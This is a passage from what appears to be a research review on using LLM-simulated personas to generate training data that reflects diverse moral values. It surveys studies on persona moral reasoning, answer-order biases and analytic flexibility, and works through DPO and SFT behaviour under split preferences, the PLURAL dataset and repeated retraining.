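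They also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage arguments for choices more typical of lower stages. This is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage can defend either choice in a dilemma. But a mismatch between reasons and choices would be a serious fault in training data. For example, a persona could explain its religious duty convincingly and then decide the next case by counting the people harmed.

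### When the developer supplies the moral outlook

Models do better when they don't have to guess a person's values. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one moral value. The models then responded to 62 political statements and briefly explained their answers. In one version they answered as the person with those values, and in another they predicted someone else's answers. For each value and version, GPT-4o rated 200 explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they drew on the supplied value.

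| Value | Answering as the person | Predicting the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Authority | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Fairness | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Loyalty | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Purity | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Utilitarianism | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Deontology | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Utilitarianism judges acts by the total good they do, while deontology holds that some acts are required or wrong whatever their consequences. For every value except deontology, the explanations mostly used the outlook the model was given. This is evidence against the idea that models give the same reasons whatever the persona. Scores were usually lower when the model answered as the person, as persona-based data requires. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model's own values interfere more when it does so.

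The poor result for deontology matters for religious minorities, because the mechanic's refusal to take part in war is based on a deontological duty. Yuan and colleagues point out that deontology covers many duties, which a few questionnaire items can't represent well. A persona that states the particular duty and where it comes from might work better, but they didn't test one.

A high score also doesn't mean that a real person would give the explanation. GPT-4o rated only how relevant the explanation was to the value, so a caricature who mentions authority in every sentence could score 5. The researchers also gave the political test to 100 people, but they compared only political positions, not the reasons for them. People who endorsed utilitarianism differed from those who rejected it in the same direction as the models did, and the same was true of deontology.

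### Moral questionnaires and debates

Personas described in other ways also change a model's moral answers. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 personas. The questionnaire has 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. The typical spread between personas' answers was roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the model.

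When the same persona answered again, the typical spread was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4, so the differences between personas were more than random noise. But Costa and colleagues did not compare the personas with real people. They also asked for the rating before the reasoning, so the reasoning can't have influenced the rating.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied personas' arguments as well as their verdicts. Four models played 500 personas, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political outlook and personality, and judged who was to blame in 131 personal disputes. Personas who disagreed then debated for up to five rounds. Political outlook and personality affected the verdicts most. In most of the models, authoritarian-right personas blamed the person describing the dispute most, and libertarian-left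 personas blamed them least.

Libertarian-left personas appealed more to emotion in their arguments, and authoritarian ones more to authority and credibility. But as the debates went on, nearly all kinds of persona made weaker appeals to emotion, authority and logic, and became more confident whether or not they had changed their minds. This shift seems to come more from the models than from the people they were simulating.

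These results may still be consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that political outlook explained almost none of the variation in moral answers, because with hundreds of personas and 131 disputes, even a very small average difference can be statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues note that many of their results agree with psychological research, such as the finding that conservatives place more weight on loyalty and authority. But a model that had learned only a textbook stereotype of conservatives would produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues also warn that persona prompts can reproduce stereotypes, such as a link between political outlook and moral rigidity.

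### Changing the case

Changing a morally important detail tests reasons better than asking for them. The closest existing experiment is by Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 moral scenarios to give them very different meanings. For example, a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original does it "to shave him" in the new version. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the new scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

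People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all 30 scenarios, the changes moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new ones. Centaur, a model trained on millions of human answers from psychology experiments, did little better than the Llama model it was built from.

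These models are small or old, and a 2026 frontier model would probably detect that the elder only got a shave. It might still miss a change that matters only to a minority, such as a ruling by the mechanic's church. Schröder and colleagues didn't use personas, so their experiment can't show whether different simulated people respond to different details.

| Study | Whom the models spoke as | What the researchers measured | Human comparison |
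|---|---|---|---|
| Machidon and colleagues | No persona | Verdicts and chosen reasons | Five annotators |
| Zhu and Lazar | No persona | Points on a checklist | Philosophers' checklists |
| Schröder and colleagues | No persona | Ratings before and after a change | Ratings only |
| Kasat and colleagues | No persona, or a moral philosopher | Stage of argument | Published estimates |
| Yuan and colleagues | People with a stated moral value | Whether explanations used the value | Political answers only |
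| Wu and Dreher | People of a given age, gender and student status | Ratings of motives | 867 people's ratings |
| Costa and colleagues | 100 varied personas | Questionnaire ratings | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 500 personas with six kinds of trait | Verdicts and style of argument | No reasons from matching people |

None of these studies compared a persona's moral reasons with those of real members of the minority it was meant to represent. Wang and colleagues collected written answers from members of minority groups but didn't compare the moral reasons in them with the personas' reasons.

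A test that could settle the matter would start with people who reach the same verdict for different reasons, such as religious pacifists and people who oppose war because of the harm it does. Both groups would judge the job repairing shell trucks and explain their answers, then judge several altered cases that each remove one possible reason for refusing. Members of both groups would need to help write these cases, because outsiders may not know which details matter. Some pacifists, for instance, may care whether a civilian or an officer gives the orders.

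The researchers would build a persona for each participant and have a model answer the same questions, with each case in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't simply stay consistent with a reason it had already written. The main measure would be

switch rate = (those who refuse the first job but accept the altered one) ÷ (those who refuse the first job)

Suppose 100 religious pacifists and their 100 personas all refuse to repair the shell trucks. If ten of the people but 60 of the personas then agree to repair the rocket defence system, the personas matched the people's refusal to repair the trucks but got the reason wrong for about half the group. If the religious personas changed their answer as often as the secular ones, the model would probably be using one reason for everyone.

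Some people would switch answers for no deep reason, as Park and colleagues' participants did when they retook the survey, so the researchers would also need to repeat the first case unchanged. They would need several altered cases for each reason too, because with 100 people in each group, a difference between switch rates of 10% and 20% is barely distinguishable from chance.

A further experiment could test whether wrong reasons cause the damage that the mechanic's example suggests. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the same verdicts, one with real members' reasons, one with the personas' reasons and one with no reasons, and then test all three on the altered cases. If the first two copies did equally well, a developer could worry less about the personas' reasons. If the copy without reasons did better than the one trained on the personas' reasons, it would be better to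 leave those reasons out.

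## Effects of prompt wording, answer order and format

A persona's answer should change when a morally important detail of the question changes, but not when only the presentation does. For example, a mechanic persona's view on taking in ageing parents shouldn't depend on whether "agree" appears above or below "disagree". A language model's answer often depends on this order, which makes it hard to tell a persona's view from a side effect of the prompt.

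### A worked example of answer order

Suppose 30% of a group agree with a statement, and a model playing the group's members adds 15 percentage points to whichever option comes first. Then 45% of the personas agree when "agree" comes first, but only 15% do when "disagree" comes first. This 30-point difference is as large as the share of the group that actually agrees.

A developer can show each order to half the personas and pool the answers. In this case the pooled share is 30%, which is correct, because "agree" gains as much from coming first as it loses from coming last. In general,

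error in the pooled share = ½ × (points gained when the option comes first − points lost when it comes last)

Suppose 30% would choose "agree" if answer order had no effect. If listing it first adds 15 points and listing it last subtracts only five, the shares are 45% and 25%, and pooling the two orders equally gives 35%.

The bias can't be symmetric when a minority is small enough, because a share can't fall below zero. If 5% of a group hold a view, the same 15-point bias gives that view 20% of the answers in one order and none in the other. Pooling the two orders gives 10%, twice the real share.

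Even a correct total can contain many wrong answers. Suppose 200 personas answer the original question, 100 in each order, and 45 of the first hundred and 15 of the second agree. The total is 60, or 30%, which is correct. But at least 15 of the 45 should have disagreed, and at least 15 more personas in the second hundred should have agreed. These errors don't matter to a pollster who publishes only totals, but they matter for steerable pluralism because at least 15% of the examples attach the wrong stance to a persona.

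### What early tests found after randomising the order

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey. Every model substantially favoured or avoided the answer labelled "A", even when the researchers moved that label to another place in the list. Labels and positions can therefore distort answers separately.

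The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible answer orders. The base models' averages were close to an equal split, whatever the question. Americans divide almost evenly when a survey asks their sex, but most answer "no" when it asks whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models gave balanced answers to both. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but this didn't consistently bring them closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an equal split on only six of the 25 questions.

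An equal split between answers can look like diversity. It also makes a model appear to represent some groups better than others, only because their members are more evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too, and argue that it partly explains an earlier finding that models poorly reflect the views of widowed people and people over 65, whose answers were unusually lopsided.

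People are also sensitive to the form of a question. In written surveys, they tend to favour options near the top of a list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five such biases. None reproduced all five, and every model changed its answers significantly when the questions contained typing errors, which hardly affect people. Llama 2 models trained with RLHF were usually more sensitive to the errors than their base versions. A model with human-like biases might help someone test a questionnaire, but a developer building training data wants answers that reflect values rather than the form of the question.

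Both studies are dated, as they tested no models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3. They also asked the questions without personas. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the probability of each answer letter, which may not match the answer a model gives when it writes a full reply.

### Newer models, with and without personas

Order effects persisted in better models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Either change often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two researchers who formatted the survey differently could therefore reach different conclusions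 about which country a model resembles.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. With a plain instruction, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the distance between two countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. This comparison is probably too harsh, because the models ran at a temperature of zero and so gave nearly the same answer every time, while the national figures were averages over many people. A real Brazilian's answers might also differ more from the Brazilian average than the Japanese average does.

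*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests these effects directly with political personas. It reports the average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with reversed answers converted back to the original scale.

| Persona | Original order | Reversed order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Conservative | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Reversing the answer options moved the averages far more than changing the persona's politics did. The liberal average was 0.04 higher than the conservative average in one order and 0.01 lower in the other. Political differences may partly cancel out in these averages, because liberals score higher on some questions and conservatives on others. Even so, an order effect this large could easily hide a modest difference between groups on a single question. The order effect was smaller, at 0.13 to 0.14, in OpinionGPT, a model designed to express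 the views of different groups.

These models favoured options near the end of the list, unlike people filling in written surveys. A developer therefore can't use a standard correction from survey research and has to measure the bias for each model and prompt.

### How to present the persona

A prompt can address the model ("You are a 64-year-old Mennonite mechanic"), describe a third person ("The respondent is a 64-year-old Mennonite mechanic") or have the mechanic introduce himself in an interview. The choice can affect the content of the answers as well as their style. Lutz and colleagues reduced stereotyping by switching to an interview format. Yuan and colleagues found that models usually drew more on a given moral value when predicting someone's answers than when answering as that person.

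Changing the language of a prompt may shift a model's answers less than developers hope. Agarwal and colleagues found that asking questions in Hindi barely moved the models they tested toward Indian opinion. Translation also changes the wording, so a difference between a model's answers in two languages doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between two cultures.

Some results survive rewording. Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the same personas in three ways and measured how far apart the personas were in a model's internal activity. The average distance stayed between 16.3 and 16.8 for a large Qwen model, and between 8.3 and 8.5 for a small one. This is good evidence that paraphrasing doesn't make personas more alike. It doesn't show that their answers stay the same, because a new wording could make every persona ten points more supportive of a policy without changing the distances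 between them.

Layout had a larger effect. In the large model, personas described in short prose were 14.6 apart on average, while those with the same attributes in JSON, a format for structured data, were 9.9 apart, about a third less. Developers who paste records from a persona dataset directly into a prompt may therefore get personas that are more alike than if they first turned each record into a sentence. But prose isn't reliably better. When personas were used to predict how well companies' social media posts would do, accuracy was 58.8% with JSON, 63.7% with the shortest prose, and 53.8% with one of the longer descriptions.

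### Neutral options, free text and reasons

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time.

Both forced-choice questions and questions with a neutral option could misrepresent a persona's views. A forced choice can make the model state a preference for someone who has none, while a neutral option lets the model avoid stating one that the person has. For example, some people think they owe more to their compatriots than to strangers, and if their personas always choose the midpoint, that view disappears from the data.

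Grief-Albert and colleagues deliberately avoided the problem of answer order by using free-text replies. These replies still have to be interpreted, though, and the study's judge model agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of a sample.

Asking a model for reasons can also change the stance it expresses. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job applicants' cover letters written to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to explain themselves before giving a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Telling them to act as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach also significantly changed their preferences on three dimensions. Persona-based training data usually contains reasons, so a developer who checks the personas with a bare multiple-choice survey may be checking different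 stances from those in the data.

### What temperature changes

Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied, but much of the extra variety comes from the same persona answering a question differently when asked again. Costa and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on their moral questionnaire at different temperatures. As the temperature rose, a persona's repeated answers quickly became less consistent, while the differences between personas' average answers changed only moderately.

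No single temperature suits every model, because consistency at a given temperature depended almost entirely on the model family. A temperature that keeps a Claude persona's opinions almost fixed might make a DeepSeek persona's opinions noticeably erratic.

### Many defensible settings, many possible results

Each of these choices may be reasonable, but together they give a researcher a lot of freedom, which social scientists call analytic flexibility. If a researcher tries many settings and reports only the best, a good match with human data may be partly luck.

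In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 real people using 252 combinations of settings. The combinations varied the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic details, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. The questions concerned racial preferences and the belief that people generally get what they deserve. Cummins checked whether each combination ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the spread of their answers, and recovered the relationship between the two topics. Combinations that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another.

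Cummins also revisited part of "Out of One, Many", in which Argyle and colleagues had compared how people's answers and characteristics were related in simulated and real data. Across 66 alternative settings, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the setting, a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that the method worked well or that it hardly worked.

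No setting does best on every measure, which is as much a problem for developers as the range of results. The settings that best reproduce the share of people who hold a view may be poor at identifying which people hold it, and persona-based data needs to get both right.

### How a formatting error becomes a value

Survey researchers who discover an order effect can go back to the questionnaire and correct their totals, but a finished training set may no longer contain the information needed to do this. Suppose a developer has 100 personas choose between "agree" and "disagree", always in that order, and then has the model write a paragraph defending each choice. With the numbers from the earlier example, 45 paragraphs would support a view that only 30 should. If the developer saves only the paragraphs, the training data won't include the list of options, and the new model will learn the view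 from all 45 paragraphs.

Generating more data doesn't correct the bias from a fixed template, because the template pushes every example in the same direction. Only random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Preference pairs can have the same problem. If a template always puts the generic answer first and the tailored one second, a model that tends to choose the second answer will make it look as if people want tailored answers. Preference training then rewards the new model for giving them.

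### Checks before training

Neumann and colleagues propose three inexpensive tests that a developer can run on simulated opinions before collecting much human data. They tried the tests on models from 2023 and 2024, which played men and women and rated the potential harm of various claims.

1. **Logical consistency.** The average person's opinion should lie somewhere between the average man's and the average woman's. Only 20% of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic met this condition. In the others, the supposedly neutral answer was more extreme than both.
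2. **Stability across updates.** The same prompt should give similar results after a minor update. Between two versions of GPT-3.5, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by 2.05 points and simulated women's by 0.50, so the update changed the apparent gap between the sexes.
3. **Agreement with expectations.** Men and women should agree that a circle is round, but differ somewhat over abortion. No model met both expectations. All three versions of GPT-3.5 produced differences on obvious facts, while GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large showed no significant difference on abortion.

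PERSONA treats an answer written without a persona as the one a "representative" user would get. Given the consistency result, that answer may not represent anyone. But passing the tests proves little, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would pass the first two. Neumann and colleagues also warn against training a model to pass such tests, because it could then pass them without simulating people any better.

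A developer can add several checks aimed at the format itself:

- Use each answer order equally often, and compare the results before pooling them. If the orders differ by more than the groups do, the question isn't ready to use.
- Vary the labels separately from the order, and try the question with and without a neutral option.
- Use several wordings and layouts for every group, and save the full prompt with each example so that errors remain traceable.
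- Put the same question to each persona several times at the intended temperature. Answers should vary much less within a persona than between personas.
- Keep one model version throughout, and choose the settings on different questions from those used to judge the result.

Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the findings by changing the format.

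None of this can reveal an error that appears in every format, such as a false belief that Mennonites refuse professional nursing.

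## Whether models trained on persona-based data hold a range of values

Even if simulated people gave accurate answers in the right proportions, a model trained on those answers might not reproduce them. Whether it does depends largely on the training objective and on whether the developer leaves the persona in the prompt during training.

### What DPO does with mixed preferences

Suppose 100 personas compare the same two answers to the question about an ageing mother. Sixty prefer answer A, which recommends assisted living, and 40 prefer answer B, which tells the user to take her in. The developer discards the personas and trains a model on the 100 preference pairs with DPO. For each pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

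loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) ÷ π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the new model gives a response, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the setting β lets the new model drift further from the starting model during training.

The square brackets contain the model's shift towards the preferred response, relative to its shift towards the rejected one. Call β times this quantity m for the personas who prefer A. For those who prefer B, it is −m, so the average loss over all 100 pairs is

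average loss = −0.6 × log σ(m) − 0.4 × log σ(−m)

The average is lowest when σ(m) = 0.6, which means e^m = 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Undoing the multiplication by β gives the new model's odds of A against B:

π(A) ÷ π(B) = (π₀(A) ÷ π₀(B)) × 1.5^(1/β)

If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of answer A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model therefore gives answer B 1.7% of the time, although 40% of the personas preferred it.

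| Personas who prefer the minority answer | Its share at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | About 1 in 3.5 billion |

When 60% of personas prefer A and 40% prefer B, DPO treats the split as evidence that A is slightly better, as though all the personas shared one set of tastes and sometimes made mistakes. As in the coffee and tea example, the trained model then chooses A almost every time if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is weak.

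SFT on the same preferences would use 60 copies of A and 40 of B. Its average loss is −0.6 × log π(A) − 0.4 × log π(B), which is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives A exactly 60% of the time. A model that gave A 58 times as often as B would have a loss of 1.64, mostly from the 40 copies of B, because it gives B so little probability. In theory, then, SFT trains a model towards distributional pluralism, unlike DPO.

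These outcomes assume unlimited training and data that compares the two answers directly. Real training usually stops well before that limit, and a dataset seldom contains the same pair 100 times. In PERSONA, the rejected response is always a generic one, so DPO would push the model away from the generic answer and towards both A and B, but the loss wouldn't determine the balance between them.

### Keeping the persona in the prompt

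If each training example includes its persona, the model can learn different answers for different personas. Pairs from the 60 personas push it towards A, and pairs from the other 40 push it towards B, when the prompt describes someone like the personas in that group. This makes the model steerable, so a developer can still get the 60/40 split by drawing personas in those proportions and asking the model to answer as each one.

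Persona-based training may hardly change a model's answers to prompts without a persona, because it only teaches the model how to respond when one is given. A developer who wants the default answers to reflect a range of values also has to include training examples without personas.

DPO can also nearly eliminate a minority view among people who share a persona. In the religious community, 30 of 100 members reject the usual position on divorce. If the prompts identify people only as members of the community, the DPO optimum favours the usual position by (70 ÷ 30)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The model keeps the minority view only if the dissenters' personas contain something that sets them apart, such as an earlier survey answer about marriage.

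### Training pairs built from survey answers

The fullest test of training on persona-based data is *PLURAL*, by Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on "Fluent but Foreign", the study of Indian models. *PLURAL* starts with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries.

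The survey's questions fall into 59 groups. Agarwal and colleagues kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should learn obedience. They dropped questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and questions about personal belief and practice, such as belief in God. This selection makes sense for an assistant that gives advice, but it removes some of the evidence about why a religious person holds a value.

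They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and question group, they gave a language model the person's demographic details and survey answers. The model wrote five situations in which that person might ask for advice, each with one response that fitted the person's answers and one that took a contrary position. In a second request, a model expanded both responses into full replies. They assigned the work at random to GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which limits the influence of any one model's tendencies.

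In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against joining and suggests reporting the dangers through official channels. In another, a Zimbabwean asks whether caring for elderly parents may come before military service.

Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets, each a prompt with two responses. But 2,000 people, 41 question groups and five triplets per group make 410,000, which fits the sizes of the training sets for individual countries better.

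PLURAL's prompts often include details from a persona, such as the person's age, family or village, but they leave out the survey answers. Two Zimbabwean farmers in similar circumstances could ask nearly the same question about military service and prefer opposite replies, and a model would have little information to tell them apart. In such cases, DPO favours the reply that the majority prefers.

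### Whether the data keeps the survey's variety

Agarwal and colleagues checked their data before training on it, using 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They trained a simple program to guess a person's country, to test whether the generated responses still reflected the differences between countries. The program was right 89.4% of the time from the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated responses. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

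For the second figure, they turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the preferred one's, and averaged the results for each person. Subtracting cancels local details that appear in both responses but not those that appear in only one, so the program may have picked up some clues unrelated to values.

To check variety within countries, the researchers measured how far apart each pair of people from the same country was, first in the survey and then in the generated data. The two sets of distances differed by only about 5% of the average distance. This is encouraging, but the researchers divided every distance by the average for its own dataset, because the two kinds of data use different scales. The result would therefore be the same if generation had halved all the differences between people. Matching distances also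 don't establish that the people with unusual views in the survey are the ones with unusual views in the generated data.

Agarwal and colleagues did a more direct check by reading 50 triplets themselves, and judged that 98% were faithful to the person's survey answers. They also found a few slips, including Western names in a Malaysian story and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Only 3.3% of the questions written for similar people were close in meaning, so these people did not simply receive the same story.

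With only 100 people per country, the sample is in any case too small to show much of the variety within a minority.

### Results from training one model per country

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries, using DPO (β = 0.1) and one pass through about 18,000 triplets. They tested them against GLOBE, a study of over 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power and loyalty to family and other close groups.

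Each version responded to 900 dilemmas, 100 per dimension. One asks whether a company should share out bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored every response from 1 to 7, and the researchers calculated

error = the average, over nine dimensions, of |model's mean score − country's score|

Training reduced the error for all five countries, by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Even putting the country's actual GLOBE scores in the prompt often didn't help. Evaluators in three countries also judged the trained models' responses more typical of their country overall. Only the Brazilian version was given a general knowledge test, and its accuracy did not fall.

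The gains were smaller with other models. For Brazil, training reduced the error by 6.7% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and by 6.0% on the 14B version, though the researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings for those models.

Training did not noticeably improve the match with countries' scores on two dimensions. Scores for humane orientation moved further from the countries' scores on average, and scores for gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may keep the gender equality scores from changing, because matching some countries would require replies that favour men for jobs. Their data includes such replies wherever a respondent held that view, and they let developers decide how to handle them.

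For India, PLURAL was also compared with data made from about 1,300 Persona Hub personas whose descriptions contained "india". These personas went through the same two-step process.

| Training data for the Indian version | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 triplets from Persona Hub | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 triplets from PLURAL | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All of PLURAL's Indian triplets | 0.943 | −27.7% |

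With equal amounts of data, the survey-based triplets reduced the error more than twice as much. This is the best available evidence that real answers make better training material than a model's guesses from a short description. However, the people also differed, so the result can't be attributed to the answers alone. The survey respondents were a representative sample of Indians, whereas the Persona Hub characters came from web text, and a search for "india" would also return characters from Indiana unless the researchers removed them.

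### How little the trained models differ

The five trained versions turned out much more alike than the five countries. For each pair of countries, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the average difference between their scores on the nine dimensions, then averaged over all the pairs. The result was 0.494 points for the real countries and 0.089 for the models:

variation retained = 0.089 ÷ 0.494 = about 18%

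The word "retained" could mislead, because all five versions started as the same model. DPO created this 18% rather than reducing it from a larger amount. The figure also measures only how far apart the models are, so five models could be as far apart as the countries and still all be wrong.

SFT on the preferred responses alone produced 23% of the real variation after one pass and 30% after two. Agarwal and colleagues compare the 30% with DPO's 18%, but DPO had only one pass, so the like-for-like comparison is 23% with 18%. The rise after a second pass suggests that the models simply hadn't learned the data very thoroughly. The 58-to-1 effect is a poor explanation for the similarity between countries, because exaggerating each country's majority would tend to push countries further apart wherever their majorities disagree.

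The error for India fell by 0.361 points, from 1.304 to 0.943. If two models differ by 0.089 points on average across the nine dimensions, their errors for any given country can't differ by more than 0.089. So if the Indian version differed from the others by a typical amount, a version trained on Japanese or Brazilian data would have reduced the error for India by at least 0.27 points, about three quarters of the improvement. The models probably learned mostly a shift away from Llama's usual answers that suited all five countries, and only a little that was specific to India. Scoring each version against the other countries' profiles would show whether this is right.

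These tests also don't measure the range of values within any one model. Each version gave a single response to each dilemma, at a temperature of zero, and the researchers compared averages. A model that gave every Indian the average Indian's answer could score perfectly. Agarwal and colleagues checked variety within countries in the training data but not in the models trained on it.

### Why candidate responses have to differ

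PLURAL deliberately generates opposing responses. But when people or personas choose between responses they didn't write, their choices reveal little about their values if the responses are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. If every reply is secular, a religious person may choose based on length or tone, and training will teach the model those preferences instead of the person's values.

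Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values on the two axes of the World Values Survey map: traditional or secular, and survival or self-expression. Within every country, people's choices ranged widely over both axes. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' answers were in the secular, self-expressive corner, where only 41% of people's preferences fell.

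Drawing several responses from one model barely widened the range of values. On average, 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented response. These figures rose to 60% and 53% when a single prompt asked for four responses that "represent diverse values". The prompt didn't name any values, so the models could evidently produce these views but seldom did without a request for diversity.

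To test whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses that one Llama model generated together when asked for diversity. GPT-4o marked which response in each pair was closer to a chosen value, such as traditionalism. The researchers then trained Llama models on these labels with SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained models expressed the value more than the original model did.

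With either of the first two sets, the trained models won close to half the comparisons, about what they would have won without training. With the third set, they won around 70% to 90%. Prompting one model for variety was therefore more useful than sampling 21 models in the ordinary way. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the outcome. This is reasonable for testing what a model can learn from given candidates, but it gives little evidence of whether real traditionalists would recognise their views. Each model also learned only one value, so the experiment doesn't show that one model can hold several.

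Asking a model for diverse values may still leave out those of a small church's members, because the model selects which values to include and there is room for only four.

Zhang and colleagues then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. Most preference datasets have one judge per prompt, which makes it impossible to tell a 60/40 split from unanimity, and even ten judges can easily miss a small minority.

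Community Alignment did worse than PLURAL on the GLOBE test. Training on its comparisons improved results moderately for India and not at all for Brazil, although it had more examples than PLURAL for both countries. Its participants chose the reply they liked best, and such choices reflect many things besides values.

### What repeated training does

None of these experiments trained a second model on the output of the first, the step at which minority views are most at risk. Falahati and colleagues did study many rounds of retraining, and proved that two views can both survive if the developer alternates at random between two reward functions. Their theorem, described earlier, relies on an assumption about compromises that matters a great deal for moral questions.

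In each round, the share of an answer is multiplied by

multiplier = q × e^(r₁) ÷ Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^(r₂) ÷ Z₂

The two groups give an answer the scores r₁ and r₂, and a fraction q of selections use the first group's scores. Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over everything the model currently produces. An answer becomes more common if its multiplier is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. The theorem assumes the multiplier stays below 1 for every answer that isn't close to either group's favourite.

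Suppose the groups have equal influence, each gives its own favourite answer a score of 4 and the other group's favourite a 0, and the model produces the two favourites equally often. Both averages are then 27.8. A compromise that both groups score at 3 has a multiplier of 0.72, so it disappears. One that both score at 3.5 has a multiplier of 1.19, so it spreads until it displaces both favourites. On the question of ageing parents, "take her in if you possibly can" might be such an answer. Few people would object to it, but the model would no longer express the strict view of the duty. Falahati and colleagues say that such an answer belongs in the analysis as a further high-scoring region, which keeps the mathematics valid but doesn't prevent the loss of the strict view.

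Their experiments are also less reassuring about minority preferences than the theorem. In a simplified simulation, a preference applied 10% of the time accounted for about 9% of the output. With a real image generator, it accounted for almost none. The researchers retrained the generator 25 times on its own pictures, choosing between two preferences that each favoured one class of image, such as aeroplanes. They measured variety by entropy, which is zero if every picture belongs to the same class. The middle column below gives the entropy a generator would have if it produced only the two favoured classes, in the same proportions as the preferences.

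| How often the less common preference applied | Entropy if the classes had matched | Entropy measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.10 |

With only one preference, the entropy was 0.03. Applying a second preference in up to 30% of selections therefore made little or no difference to the variety of the output. The two preferences may have been too similar, or the generator may have learned the rarer class badly from a few hundred pictures per round. Either problem could also occur with a moral minority.

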